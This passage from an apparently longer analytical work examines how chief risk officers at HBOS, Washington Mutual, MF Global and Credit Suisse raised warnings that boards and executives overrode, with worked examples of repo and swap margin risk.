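Other directors have also disputed Moore's story. The Treasury Committee's *Oral Evidence* (2009) records that HBOS's former chairman, Lord Stevenson, and Andy Hornby, who had run Retail in 2004 and later succeeded Crosby, gave evidence on February 10, 2009. The journalist Ian Fraser writes that Crosby's former boardroom colleagues and Moore contradicted each other before the committee that year, and The Herald says that Crosby and Moore did too. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA on February 11, after the publicity about Moore's memorandum, but his resignation does not settle why HBOS dismissed Moore.

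### An inquiry by the bank's own auditor

When Moore took his complaint to the FSA on December 20, 2004, the supervisors told him they would consider it but could not say how they would follow up. The next day the FSA sent HBOS a letter expressing "confidence in the calibre and expertise" of Group Risk and internal audit. That month it also lowered the bank's capital requirement back to 9 percent. The FSA's confidence rested largely on a review that another accounting firm, PwC, had carried out earlier in the year. PwC had found HBOS's risk management generally sound but thought it too early to judge the part Moore had recently taken over.

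In response to the complaint, the FSA suspended its approval of Dawson and discussed with HBOS who should investigate. Ellis had first thought of PwC, but the supervisors saw a possible conflict because PwC had just reviewed the same risk function. They recognized that KPMG also had a possible conflict, since it audited HBOS, but preferred it because they had generally been more satisfied with its work. They thought they could reduce the conflict by using staff from outside the audit practice and obtaining Moore's formal consent. There is no record that they considered a third firm.

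HBOS never obtained that consent. One of the two KPMG partners on the inquiry had also worked in the same team as Moore when Moore was at the firm, and it is not clear that anyone told the FSA. The Independent reported that the FSA had asked KPMG to investigate, but according to the FCA and PRA, HBOS's audit committee made the appointment after consulting the FSA. Because HBOS was the client, the FSA had no formal role in approving the terms of reference. The audit committee that chose KPMG had also received Moore's reports, and its members were potential witnesses.

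KPMG interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours. It credited Moore with strengthening his department but thought he should have cleared up confusion about its purpose. It described his relationship with Dawson as difficult and concluded that he had lost his job because of bad relationships rather than good work. Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* describes this finding as a rejection of the claim that he had been "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions."

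Those two explanations are hard to separate. Moore's job was to criticize Retail's selling, and Dawson had been responsible for part of it. A compliance officer who does this will probably have some bad relationships, whether he does it well or clumsily. KPMG relied heavily on the non-executive directors, who criticized Moore so outspokenly that KPMG regarded the case against him as largely incontestable. Their opinion carries more weight than that of the executives he had criticized. Yet Moore quotes a message dated November 30, 2004, in which Hobson calls the feedback on Moore's team "very positive" and endorses it. Either the directors disagreed with each other or some of them distinguished Moore's results from his manner.

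Moore told the FCA and PRA that he had not objected at the outset to KPMG or its partners conducting the inquiry. In February 2009 he complained that KPMG had failed to interview key witnesses, and in April 2013 he asked in the Sunday Herald why the bank's auditors had been looking into his allegations at all. By his February 2009 account, HBOS settled his claim soon after his lawyers challenged the report. It paid him substantial damages in mid-2005, and he signed a confidentiality agreement. The payment is weak evidence about the reason for his dismissal, because a bank may settle to avoid publicity as well as to avoid losing.

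The FCA and PRA agreed with Moore about KPMG's appointment, calling it "inappropriate even by the standards of the time," and criticized the supervisors for not pressing HBOS to get his consent. But they also thought the inquiry had been comprehensive and that the FSA had reasonably relied on it. Crosby had complained to KPMG that it interviewed "far too many people for far too long" in a hostile style, which suggests that the investigators had not set out to please him. In 2009, Moore had wondered whether the FSA felt constrained because Crosby had sat on its board since January 2004. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that Crosby had used undue influence over the supervision of HBOS.

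The article *HBOS collapse* (Moore, 2015) appeared the day after the FCA and PRA published their report, under a headline calling Paul Moore "finally vindicated." He had been right about the choice of investigator, but the regulators did not overturn KPMG's finding on why he lost his job.

### Group Risk after Moore

Dawson became group risk director in January 2005 with no experience of risk management. HBOS had hired a headhunter to look for outside candidates, but once the FSA had accepted PwC's review, the bank chose an internal appointment because that was much cheaper. The FSA's supervisors worried that she would be overseeing her own former business. They also doubted how open she would be with them, since she had denied that she and Moore had ever disagreed. Crosby replied that she had to succeed in the job to use it as "a launch pad for a more senior role." The FSA approved her after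 KPMG presented its preliminary findings in March 2005.

Dawson was promoted after about a year. Dan Watkins, who also had no risk experience, replaced her in March 2006 and left 18 months later to run Retail. His successor, Peter Hickman, had little experience of credit risk. Ellis had retired in October 2004 and Smith left in late 2005, so within about a year HBOS lost the three most senior and best-qualified people responsible for risk. Dawson maintained that she had a strong team with specialist support.

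Her own evidence also shows how little power the post had. She said Group Risk had influence rather than authority and could not veto any decision. The finance director and chief executive did not invite her to the meetings where they challenged each division's business plan. A group-wide risk committee, created in 2005 to look at how risks in different divisions might combine, met once.

Group Risk was especially weak at overseeing lending to companies. It reviewed a sample of loans after the bank had approved them and checked only whether staff had followed the process. In practice, the heads of Corporate and International signed off each other's large loans. When Corporate reached its limit for lending to an industry, HBOS typically raised the limit, as Lehman did. In May 2006 a risk committee asked how much HBOS as a whole had lent against property, and several of the bank's businesses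 could not supply the figures. Hickman later said that Group Risk challenged Retail much more effectively than it challenged Corporate.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of members of both Houses, reported on HBOS in April 2013. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) reproduces its main conclusions. The commission called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness in the bank" and said the weaknesses were "a matter of design, not accident." It blamed Crosby, who was responsible for the design, Hornby, who failed to correct it, and particularly Stevenson, who was chairman throughout.

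The FCA and PRA were less critical of the design. They thought the structure was broadly suitable and similar to those of other banks, but that HBOS had run it badly. The commission's phrase is fair if it refers to the appointments, because HBOS deliberately used the top risk job as a stage in an executive's career, and Crosby told the regulator about it.

### Whether he warned of what sank the bank

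HBOS depended heavily on wholesale funding, money borrowed from financial markets instead of from depositors. After Lehman's bankruptcy, lenders in those markets became even less willing to lend to HBOS, and on October 1, 2008, HBOS turned to the Bank of England for emergency cash. According to the FCA and PRA, the shortage of cash largely reflected doubts about whether HBOS was solvent. Most of its eventual losses were in two divisions.

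| Division | Loans and securities | Losses, 2008 to 2011 | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | £258 billion | £6.6 billion | 3% |
| Corporate | £123 billion | £21.9 billion | 18% |
| International | £62 billion | £15.5 billion | 25% |
| Treasury, which managed the bank's funding and investments | £79 billion | £6.9 billion | 9% |

The total was £52.6 billion, including £1.7 billion that the FCA and PRA could not assign to a division. The commission, working with less detailed data, had estimated £25 billion for Corporate and £14.5 billion for International. Commercial property caused much of the damage in both divisions.

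Retail held about half of these assets and accounted for an eighth of the losses, mainly on credit cards and unsecured loans. The FCA and PRA did not think Retail's losses would have threatened the whole bank's solvency. The commission thought the losses in Corporate, International and Treasury would have made HBOS insolvent even without a funding crisis.

Moore's warnings in 2004 were chiefly about Retail. The sentence he wanted in the board's minutes concerned Retail's sales plans, and the report he circulated to the audit committee concerned controls at Halifax, the retail business. In December 2004 he told the FSA that he had good and constructive relations with every other division. In his 2009 memorandum he claimed more broadly that he had told HBOS it was "going too fast" and was a serious risk to financial stability. He may well have given that warning, but the passages he quotes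 from the time are about selling.

Moore has a better case on the bank's culture. In Corporate, too, controls lagged behind growth and managers resented being questioned, and these problems did far more harm there. A board that took his point about culture seriously might have hired an experienced risk director with a direct line to the non-executives. But to prevent the losses, the new director would also have needed reliable figures on property lending and the power to stop loans, and HBOS's group risk directors had neither.

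Following Moore's specific advice might even have made things worse. In June 2007 HBOS's executives raised Corporate's profit targets to make up for disappointing results in Retail. If Retail had deliberately slowed its sales in 2005, the executives might have looked to Corporate for the missing profit sooner.

Smith did not predict the failure either. In March 2005 she warned the FSA that senior managers put little weight on improving risk management and that HBOS was deliberately failing to provide enough resources. The supervisors noted that she had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain her negative tone, and took no significant action. But she also told them she was satisfied that controls matched the risks everywhere except in the international businesses, an assurance that would cover Corporate.

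In the three years after the merger, the FSA identified both the danger that HBOS's controls would not keep up with its growth and the bank's reliance on wholesale funding. Unlike Moore, the FSA could demand more capital and make HBOS answer its concerns, but the commission found that the FSA was too easily satisfied that HBOS had dealt with them.

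## Washington Mutual and MF Global, where risk officers went to the board

Moore had wanted the holder of his post at HBOS to report directly to a non-executive director. The CROs of Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank in the United States, and MF Global, a commodities broker, could raise concerns with directors, and both did. In February 2008 Ronald Cathcart told a director of Washington Mutual that senior managers were keeping him from doing his job, and he lost it within weeks. In November 2010 Michael Roseman showed MF Global's board how its European government bonds could drain the firm's cash. At the same meeting the directors raised the limit on those bonds, and two months later MF Global replaced him. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy in October 2011.

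### Vanasek's attempts to limit risky lending

Washington Mutual had $300 billion in assets when it failed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. From 2004 it had pursued higher profits through riskier home loans, many of them subprime, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit. The Los Angeles Times' *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored* reported the senators' finding that the bank made eight times as much from selling a subprime loan on Wall Street as from selling a traditional fixed-rate one. The bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), recommended that managers write down the new strategy and have the directors approve it. The subcommittee found that the directors approved it in January 2005, so they, like Lehman's directors, had agreed to take more risk before the losses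 came.

James Vanasek became Washington Mutual's first CRO in 2004, after serving as its chief credit officer since 1999. Vanasek (2010) told senators in *Statement of James G. Vanasek* that he had tried repeatedly to cap the share of high-risk and subprime loans. When speculators were taking too many loans on homes they did not live in, he imposed a moratorium on such lending. He also tried to limit loans for which the bank did not verify the borrower's income. He doubted that these efforts helped much without solid executive support. Managers in the mortgage business encouraged exceptions to the lending policy. Loan salespeople earned more for volume than for quality, and they constantly threatened to leave for Countrywide, a rival lender, if the bank rejected their applications.

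At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive rallied thousands of managers with the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes." Vanasek spoke next and told them the slogan needed to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No." Many colleagues thought he was risking his career.

That year he also personally asked Kerry Killinger, the chairman and chief executive, to have the bank take out a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* disowning some of the industry's practices, such as lending subprime borrowers the full value of a house. He admitted that the bank would lose business and some of its loan sellers. Killinger may have had good reasons to reject such a drastic proposal, but Vanasek said he never got a response.

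Vanasek also lost to the bank's outside auditor, which made him cut the $1.8 billion reserve for bad loans by $500 million because accountants thought reserves should reflect recent losses, which were low. He had little influence, but the bank did not dismiss him for objecting. He retired in December 2005.

### Cathcart's exclusion and dismissal

Cathcart succeeded him that month after more than 20 years in risk management at other banks. In *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart*, Cathcart (2010) said he learned the extent of the lending strategy only after he started. He found a risk department cut off from the rest of the bank, so he placed risk managers inside each of the four business units. In an interview published by Duke University (2022), he said the risk chief for Home Loans reported both to him and to the head of Home Loans, an arrangement he thought regulators would probably object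 to now.

He capped the bank's exposure to California, tightened the standards for subprime loans and started a monthly credit review with executives. But the business units were responsible for applying these controls, and his department had no say over how Long Beach, the bank's subprime lender, approved its loans. Even so, new subprime lending fell significantly in 2006, which he attributed partly to the tighter standards, and it never reached the share planned in the strategy.

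Cathcart did less about option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let the borrower choose how much to pay each month. A borrower who owes $2,000 in interest and pays $1,200 adds $800 to the debt, and may end up owing more than the house is worth if prices fall. Cathcart said that "in hindsight" these loans were a significant factor in the bank's failure, but the controls he listed include no specific limit on them.

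As the housing market worsened in late 2007 and early 2008, senior managers increasingly left him out of their meetings, including those with the bank's financial advisers. He stopped receiving board papers in advance, and the managers who set the board's agenda dropped him from it. He testified that he had become "fully isolated" by January 2008, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Ex-WaMu CEO defends bank’s actions before failure* (2010).

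Cathcart told the OTS and the board that losses were growing at unprecedented rates, and he worried that neither was seeing current estimates. In February 2008 he asked to meet a director and said that senior managers had marginalized him so much that he could no longer do his job. Killinger dismissed him within several weeks, and he left in April.

The Senate subcommittee noted that the OTS had raised problems with the bank's executives and directors five years in a row without forcing them to act. The senators blamed a culture of deference to bank managers, and Cathcart said that the OTS essentially believed in "self-regulation". In July 2008 the OTS told the board that the performance of both managers and directors was unsatisfactory. On September 8 it required the bank to sign a public agreement to correct its lending, and the bank dismissed Killinger the same day. The bank failed about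 two weeks later.

Killinger told the senators that regulators should have given the bank a chance to work through the crisis. According to PBS's *Former WaMu Exec Bank Excluded From Too Clubby to Fail Group*, he denied knowing the specifics or extent of fraud and bad loan sales, and complained that officials had kept the bank out of hundreds of meetings and calls with Wall Street executives. He pointed to solid results over most of his 18 years in charge in *Written Statement of Kerry K. Killinger* (2010). Rotella, the chief operating officer, said in *Statement of Stephen J. Rotella* (2010) that most of the bank's people and functions had nothing to do with home lending. In March 2011 the government's deposit insurer sued both men and the head of Home Loans, alleging that they had pursued risky lending without sufficient risk management though they knew the housing market was weakening.

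Killinger may have dismissed Cathcart for going to the board even if he is right about the seizure of the bank. The account of the isolation is Cathcart's own, though the timing supports him. But the exclusion began months before he approached the director, so Killinger may already have decided to replace him, in which case the meeting neither caused the dismissal nor prevented it.

### How a repo-to-maturity trade can drain cash

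MF Global had lost money for three years running when Jon Corzine became its chairman and chief executive in March 2010. Corzine, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, US senator and governor of New Jersey, wanted to turn the broker into an investment bank. That would take years, and the firm needed profits sooner. The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) describes how he sought those profits in the bonds of Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain and later Belgium.

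A repurchase agreement, or repo, is in effect a loan secured on bonds. The borrower sells the bonds for cash and promises to buy them back at a set price. The borrower normally buys them back before they mature, but in a repo-to-maturity trade the lender keeps them until maturity. Accounting rules treated this as a sale, so MF Global could take the bonds off its balance sheet and book a profit immediately. It still bore the loss if a government defaulted, and had to supply more collateral, known as margin, if the lender asked.

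Suppose a firm buys bonds worth $100 million that will pay $4 million in interest before they mature in a year. It finances them with a repo that costs about $2 million and books the remaining $2 million or so as profit on the first day. The lender holds back 3 percent of the bonds' value as protection, so the firm puts in $3 million of its own cash. If the bonds' price falls or the lender holds back more, the firm has to cover the shortfall.

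| Event | Value of the bonds | Amount the lender will advance | Firm's cash tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade begins, with 3 percent held back | $100 million | $97 million | $3 million |
| The bonds lose 5 percent of their value | $95 million | $92.15 million | $7.85 million |
| The lender raises the share held back to 15 percent | $95 million | $80.75 million | $19.25 million |

The firm has now had to find another $16.25 million to keep a trade that will earn it $2 million. It gets the cash back at maturity if the government pays in full, but a firm can run out of money before then. A lender may also demand more cash because a rating agency has downgraded the firm, even if the bonds' prices have not changed. MF Global's portfolio had reached $6.3 billion shortly before MF Global failed. For a portfolio of that size, the two changes in the table would require about $1 billion.

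### Roseman's warnings

MF Global created Roseman's post after a trader in its Memphis office lost $141.5 million on wheat futures in February 2008. Two consulting firms recommended a global CRO, and he arrived that August. Roseman said in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012) that his framework covered every category of risk, including capital and liquidity. For these bonds, capital risk meant losing money if a government defaulted, and liquidity risk meant running out of cash to meet margin calls. He reported to the chief executive and gave the board regular reports.

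Roseman and Corzine first disagreed about the risk of default. In the summer of 2010, Roseman pointed out that the market for default insurance was signaling danger. Corzine relied on a European bailout fund created that May, which would outlast the short-dated bonds he wanted to buy. They settled on a limit of $1 billion and maturities of up to 12 months. Roseman thought the firm could finance or sell a position of that size if conditions changed, so he was not yet worried about cash.

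By mid-September the positions had grown to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Roseman and Corzine had approved the increases under authority the board had delegated to them. Roseman then told Corzine that anything larger would exceed the risk appetite the board had approved and that the directors had to decide. Corzine asked the directors to approve positions of $4 billion, and they agreed.

In late October, with the positions near the new limit, executives had Roseman take a request for $4.75 billion to the board. He had told Corzine and others that the firm might not have enough cash, and they had called his scenarios implausible. Because his job included presenting such requests along with their risks, the directors heard both the case for the increase and the reasons to worry about it from him. In his statement, he does not say that he asked them to refuse.

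At the meeting on November 8, he showed what would happen if bond prices fell and lenders demanded more margin, first for each country separately and then for all countries and lenders together. Some directors found it implausible that everything could go wrong at once. The board approved the increase on condition that it would review the limits early in 2011. The same month, the clearing house that financed the trades raised the share it held back on certain Irish bonds to 15 percent, and MF Global had to meet a margin call. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, then cut the firm's rating to one notch above junk.

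| Date | Limit approved | Position of the CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1 billion | Roseman agreed, after warning about default |
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Roseman was concerned about default and increasingly about cash |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Roseman presented the request and the cash it might drain |
| March 2011 | $5.8 billion, at first temporarily | Michael Stockman, his successor, supported it |
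| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman supported it if the finance chief ensured there was enough cash |
| August 2011 | No further purchases | Stockman had recommended hedging |

Unlike Lehman, MF Global does not seem to have broken these limits. Roseman testified at the House Financial Services Committee hearing *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2* (2012) that, as he recalled, the positions never exceeded what he or the board had agreed. During his tenure, the limit was always raised before the firm took positions that would have exceeded it.

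### Why Corzine replaced Roseman

Corzine hired a search firm to find a new CRO in September 2010, the month Roseman insisted on going to the board. The firm contacted Stockman on September 16. In November Corzine told Roseman to report to Bradley Abelow, the chief operating officer, who had been Corzine's chief of staff in New Jersey. In January 2011 Roseman learned that Stockman was replacing him immediately. Roseman stayed for about a month to hand over his duties and left in March.

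Corzine told another House committee that the firm needed someone "more fully attuned to the broker-dealer side of our business." He also mentioned issues with how people worked together. Roseman fully disagreed with the remark about his experience, which included co-managing an options portfolio at a Japanese bank's trading subsidiary. He said he was not in a position to know whether he had lost the job for dissenting, though he thought his views on risk had played a part.

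Some of the evidence favors Corzine. He was replacing managers throughout the company, including the chief financial officer, and 1,400 of its 3,200 workers left during his tenure. Roseman also confirmed that Corzine let him speak freely to the board. The November presentation cannot have prompted the search, which was already under way. The September disagreement could have, but no document shows whether it did.

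The Republican majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded that the new reporting line had "effectively sidelined" Roseman and deprived the board of an independent assessment. The second conclusion goes too far. By his own account Roseman had reported to the chief executive, not the board, and both he and Stockman presented their analyses to the directors. But the change did put the CRO under an old colleague of the man whose trades he was checking. Michael Capuano, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed with a number of the staff's observations but thought others needed further comment (House Financial Services Committee, *Ranking Member Capuano Releases Addendum to Majority Staff Report on MF Global*, 2012).

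### Stockman and the question of cash

Stockman had been CRO for the Americas at UBS. Unlike Roseman, he had no formal responsibility for liquidity risk, which Roseman had warned about most forcefully in November. Stockman (2012), in *Statement of Michael G. Stockman*, nevertheless understood his duties to be "largely the same" as Roseman's, and his staff did estimate how much cash the trades might need. The CRO's role may also have begun to narrow before he arrived. In March 2010 the board had created a separate post for capital and liquidity risk, according to Gandel (2013), in *Corzine ‘sowed the seeds’ of MF Global’s destruction*. Stockman could estimate how much cash the firm would need, but he relied on the finance and treasury staff to tell him whether it had that much.

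At the hearing, Representative Stephen Fincher suggested that MF Global had replaced Roseman with a "yes man." Stockman objected, saying he had analyzed the positions, found the risk acceptable at first, and recommended hedging once markets deteriorated in July 2011.

His record supports much of this. In a March memo to the board, he called the trades "a unique opportunity" and said that default was not the focus of his analysis, although he also estimated that margin demands could reach $761 million. By July 30 he had told Corzine in writing that he did not support any further increase, and in August he told the directors that the firm might need up to $930 million. Before objecting, he had agreed with the strategy for about five months, during which the board raised the limit by $3.75 billion. Munir Javeri, the head of trading, left in June, reportedly after expressing discomfort with the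 trades.

The directors rejected hedging as too expensive. They decided to stop buying bonds and let the existing ones mature, and they ordered a plan for handling a downgrade. The finance and treasury staff led the work with help from one of Stockman's senior officers, but Stockman did not see the finished plan while he was at the firm. The plan, dated October 13, estimated that MF Global could get through a month of severe stress. The firm filed for bankruptcy on October 31.

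### The trading losses and the missing customer money

In the last week of October, MF Global reported a large quarterly loss, rating agencies cut it to junk, and customers, investors and lenders rushed to withdraw. Roseman's warning about cash turned out to matter more than whether the bonds would default. According to Stockman, none of the bonds in the trades had defaulted by February 2012, and all those that had matured had paid in full, so Corzine was right about default to that extent.

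The two former risk chiefs disagreed about how much the trades mattered. Roseman thought the firm would have survived without them. Stockman blamed a combination of the quarterly loss, the downgrades and the market's view of the bonds, and thought the firm might have survived even with the trades.

MF Global's parent company and its American brokerage had separate trustees. Louis Freeh, the parent's trustee, found that Corzine and his team had been negligent and had ignored the CRO's advice on trading strategy, according to CBS News' *MF Global trustee*. He put the losses to the company and its finance subsidiary at $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. Freeh was not neutral, because he was suing Corzine, as Financial Advisor's *Jon Corzine Sued by Trustee Over MF Global Failure* reported. Stockman believed well-informed directors and executives had made a business judgment.

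The missing customer money was a separate problem from the bonds Roseman had warned about, and Stockman had no responsibility for customer accounts. James Giddens, the brokerage's trustee, estimated that customers were short by $1.6 billion. Brokers must keep customers' money apart from their own, and the Office of James W. Giddens (2012) dated the start of the shortfall to October 26, five days before the bankruptcy. The House staff found that employees searching for cash withdrew customers' funds along with the firm's because they lacked accurate records of which was which. The failures share a cause, however. *James W. Giddens, Trustee for the Liquidation of MF Global Inc* (2012) explains that managers had not expanded the treasury department and its technology to suit the new business.

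### Why the directors did not side with the risk officers

At both firms, a risk officer who escalated a concern past the chief executive was appealing to a board that the chief executive chaired.

Washington Mutual's directors relied on senior managers to set their agenda, and in the bank's last year those managers could keep Cathcart and his loss estimates off it without a vote. The directors still bear some responsibility, because Cathcart had sent them numerous reports on weak controls in earlier years, and the OTS had formally asked them at every annual review to fix the problems at Long Beach. By February 2008, siding with Cathcart would have meant confronting a chief executive of nearly 18 years, in the middle of a crisis, over a strategy they had approved.

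MF Global's directors were better informed. They saw the positions every month and heard Roseman present his scenarios, and he later said that a lack of transparency was not the problem. But they relied on the finance staff to tell them whether the firm could find the cash it might need, and in June 2011 its internal auditors reported that the firm's stress tests were inadequate for judging this. A week before the bankruptcy, Henri Steenkamp, the finance chief whom Corzine had promoted, told Standard & Poor's that the firm's liquidity had "never been stronger."

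Opposing the trades would also have meant giving up immediate profits while MF Global was still losing money. In February 2011 one director, Martin Glynn, told Stockman to expect "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits to make up for weak earnings elsewhere. The directors risked losing Corzine, too. The share price had risen more than 12 percent the day after the firm announced his appointment, and a Standard & Poor's analyst had written that he made the company more credible. When the directors asked to discuss the bonds without management in June 2011, Corzine said outside the meeting that if they did not think he was the "right guy," maybe they should find someone else. According to Stockman's second-hand account, Corzine made a similar offer to the directors themselves in August.

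They kept him and raised the limit in June, then stopped the buying in August, when the positions totaled about $7.4 billion, or four and a half times the firm's equity. In November 2010, refusing Roseman's request would have cost them only the profit on another $750 million of bonds.

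## Credit Suisse and the Archegos loss of 2021

Cathcart's and Roseman's warnings reached a director, but at Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, warnings about a client, Archegos Capital Management, stopped several levels lower. Archegos defaulted on March 26, 2021, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's risk staff had watched Archegos exceed its limits for almost a year. They had the power to veto credit they thought unacceptable, but they mostly accepted what the business side proposed.

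The fullest account is the July 2021 report by a special committee of Credit Suisse's directors. It found that staff who had the facts failed to act on them, though without ill intent. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the committee and conducted more than 80 interviews. The committee was not neutral, because the board had an interest in showing that no one had told the directors. Regulators confirmed most of the committee's account in 2023, although the British regulator took some of its facts from the committee's report.

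### How the margin shrank

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. In 2012 his earlier firm, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and settled allegations of insider trading. It returned its outside investors' money and became Archegos, with about $500 million. Credit Suisse kept it as a client. In October 2018 the bank's financial crime staff decided to suspend the relationship, intending to end it, but the business objected, and within a week the compliance teams in New York and London had changed their minds.

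Archegos made most of its later bets through total return swaps, in which the client pays the bank interest and any fall in the price of certain shares, and the bank pays the client any rise. The bank usually buys the shares itself so that its gains or losses on them offset those on the swap. It then earns its fees whichever way the price moves, as *Archegos* (2023), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, explains. But if the price falls and the client cannot pay, the bank bears the loss on the shares.

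Collateral is supposed to cover that danger. The two sides exchange variation margin every day as the price changes. Initial margin is a deposit the client makes at the start to cover any further fall in price between a default and the sale of the shares. Credit Suisse fixed Archegos's initial margin in dollars for the life of each swap, typically 24 months, so it shrank as a percentage of the position's value whenever the price rose.

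Suppose a client takes out a swap on $100 million of shares and posts initial margin of 7.5 percent, the rate Archegos paid from 2019. The shares rise, and the client withdraws its gains. The price then drops 20 percent and the client defaults.

| Value before the drop | Initial margin held | Margin as a share of the position | Drop of 20 percent | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $7.5 million | 7.5% | $20 million | $12.5 million |
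| $150 million | $7.5 million | 5% | $30 million | $22.5 million |
| $200 million | $7.5 million | 3.75% | $40 million | $32.5 million |

The bank's possible loss grows from $12.5 million to $32.5 million without any new trades. If the bank had used dynamic margining, recalculating the margin every day at 20 percent of the current value, the same drop would have cost it nothing. Credit Suisse already used dynamic margining for the shares that Archegos bought outright with borrowed money.

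Until 2019 Archegos posted margin of about 20 percent on its swaps. In May of that year it asked for a lower rate, pointing out that another bank offered better terms. Its swaps were then mostly bets on falling prices, which offset the shares it owned. The business's own risk team, which set margins, and the independent credit risk team, which set limits, both approved 7.5 percent. The lower rate was defensible at the time, because Archegos's combined margin was almost three times what Credit Suisse expected to lose in a severe crash. Archegos also agreed to post extra margin on any position larger than two days' trading volume in the shares, but Credit Suisse never charged it.

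Archegos then began using the cheaper swaps to bet on rising prices. By September 1, 2020, such bets made up about three-quarters of its $9.5 billion portfolio at the bank, so the original reason for the low rate no longer applied. The average margin on its swaps was 5.9 percent.

### A milder test and higher limits

The credit risk team set limits on two measures of how much the bank could lose on Archegos. Potential exposure estimates the most the bank might lose if a client defaults, at 95 percent confidence. Stress exposure is the estimated loss in a specified market crash, after subtracting the client's margin. The scenario usually used for Archegos, called Severe Equity Crash, assumed that share prices fell 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in Japan and emerging markets.

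By April 2020 potential exposure was $203 million, ten times the limit. The credit risk team asked the business's own risk team whether it was comfortable with the margin, and the business's team said it was. Both measures kept rising that summer.

| Measure | Limit in mid-2020 | Exposure reached | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | $20 million | $528 million in August 2020 | Limit raised to $50 million in early 2021 |
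| Stress exposure | $250 million | $828 million in July 2020 | Milder test from September 2020; limit raised to $500 million in early 2021 |
| Stress exposure at the British subsidiary that held the swaps, under a separate test | $400 million | $799 million in September 2020 | Limit raised temporarily to $900 million; swaps moved in December to a subsidiary with an $800 million limit |

The head of the business's own risk team died in an accident in February 2020. Managers replaced him with a colleague who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing and had been the salesman for Archegos. The new head had never worked in risk, and he remained Archegos's main contact. HBOS had similarly filled its top risk post with a sales executive. At Credit Suisse, the new head also had to demand collateral from a client he had spent years trying to keep happy.

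On August 25 the credit risk team insisted that Archegos could not add to its bets on rising prices at the existing margin. Within days the former salesman asked the team to use a milder test, called Bad Week, which assumed price falls of 20 and 30 percent instead of 30 and 45. He argued that Archegos held large, easily traded companies and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The team agreed, although Archegos still had almost twice the permitted stress exposure.

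According to the *Final Notice* (2023) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank regulator, Credit Suisse ordinarily kept Bad Week for clients with very liquid portfolios, often with dynamic margining. Risk managers told the regulator that the bank rarely used it for clients like Archegos. The companies were large, but Archegos held so much of a few of them that the bank could not have sold the shares quickly. The right to end the swaps was also of little use if no one was willing to exercise it, and the business regarded even its right to demand more initial margin at three days' notice as a "nuclear" option, because using it might end the relationship.

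Staff had some excuse for doubting the bank's estimates of potential exposure. The bank had changed its model in January 2020, and some of the large estimates turned out to come from faulty data. The Prudential Regulation Authority thought the doubts were unwarranted because the bank confirmed the model's accuracy in February 2021. The regulator seems to have overrated the model, which estimated potential exposure at about $220,000 on March 5, three weeks before the default.

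The stress tests gave a better warning but also understated the danger. They assumed that all share prices in a region would fall together, so Archegos's bets against whole stock indexes appeared to cancel out much of the risk on its few large holdings. At the end of January 2021, the severe test showed a loss of $1.46 billion, about a quarter of what the bank eventually lost. Even so, the controls had detected that the bank was far over its limits, which was reason enough to act.

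### An objection that faded

On September 3, 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that the business's own risk team was not "adequately staffed to be reliable." He wrote that the colleagues he had trusted to "have a backbone" had left and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running the team. His supervisor agreed that the team was not doing enough about Archegos.

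When they pressed the team the next day, they heard that it was making progress. This was partly true, as Archegos soon moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares away from the bank and added bets against stock indexes, and the traders refused some of its requests. But on September 9 the traders renewed six of its swaps, worth $78 million, for two years at the old 7.5 percent. The special committee found no evidence that anyone had asked the credit risk team.

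The credit risk team then put Archegos on the agenda for the first meeting of a new counterparty oversight committee on September 29. The committee was the right place to take the objection, since the investment bank's CRO and chief operating officer co-chaired it and the head of the equities business was a member. But the former salesman told the meeting that the two risk teams had already agreed on four steps, including higher margin on new trades, and no one challenged the plan. The committee, which one member told investigators had no "teeth," set no deadline for ending the breaches. It asked the credit risk team to report any changes and said it would return to the client at a future meeting, without setting a date. It did so more than five months later.

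Three days after the meeting, the analyst asked that Archegos be allowed to exceed the British subsidiary's stress limit. He wrote that his team had been "accommodative" of a gradual approach and that a sudden increase in margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship." He had adopted the business's argument within a month of complaining that no one in the business would stand up to clients.

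The request was for $900 million, only $100 million below the subsidiary's limit for top-rated clearing houses and major governments. London risk staff had noted its drawbacks, including the time needed to sell such concentrated holdings. The Prudential Regulation Authority found no evidence that anyone passed those points on to the senior risk officer, who approved the request the same day. He was chief risk officer of both British subsidiaries and of the investment bank, and also co-chaired the oversight committee, so a concern raised through any of these channels reached the same man.

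In January 2021 the credit risk team downgraded Archegos to a rating for which the bank's guidelines recommended a potential exposure limit of $10 million. In the same review, the team proposed raising the client's limit from $20 million to $50 million. Senior risk managers remarked on the "unusual set of facts" but approved the increase after a brief call. The exposure was about $46 million when the team wrote the review, so the new limit ended the breach without reducing the risk, as had happened at Lehman. By January 21 the exposure had already passed $200 million.

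The analyst's supervisor made the strongest attempt to change course on February 9. He wanted to collect about $1 billion more in initial margin from Archegos and return to the severe test. He also asked what use the bank's contractual rights were if it would not exercise them against a reluctant client. The former salesman replied that demanding $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business." The bank asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which it already held as excess collateral for Archegos.

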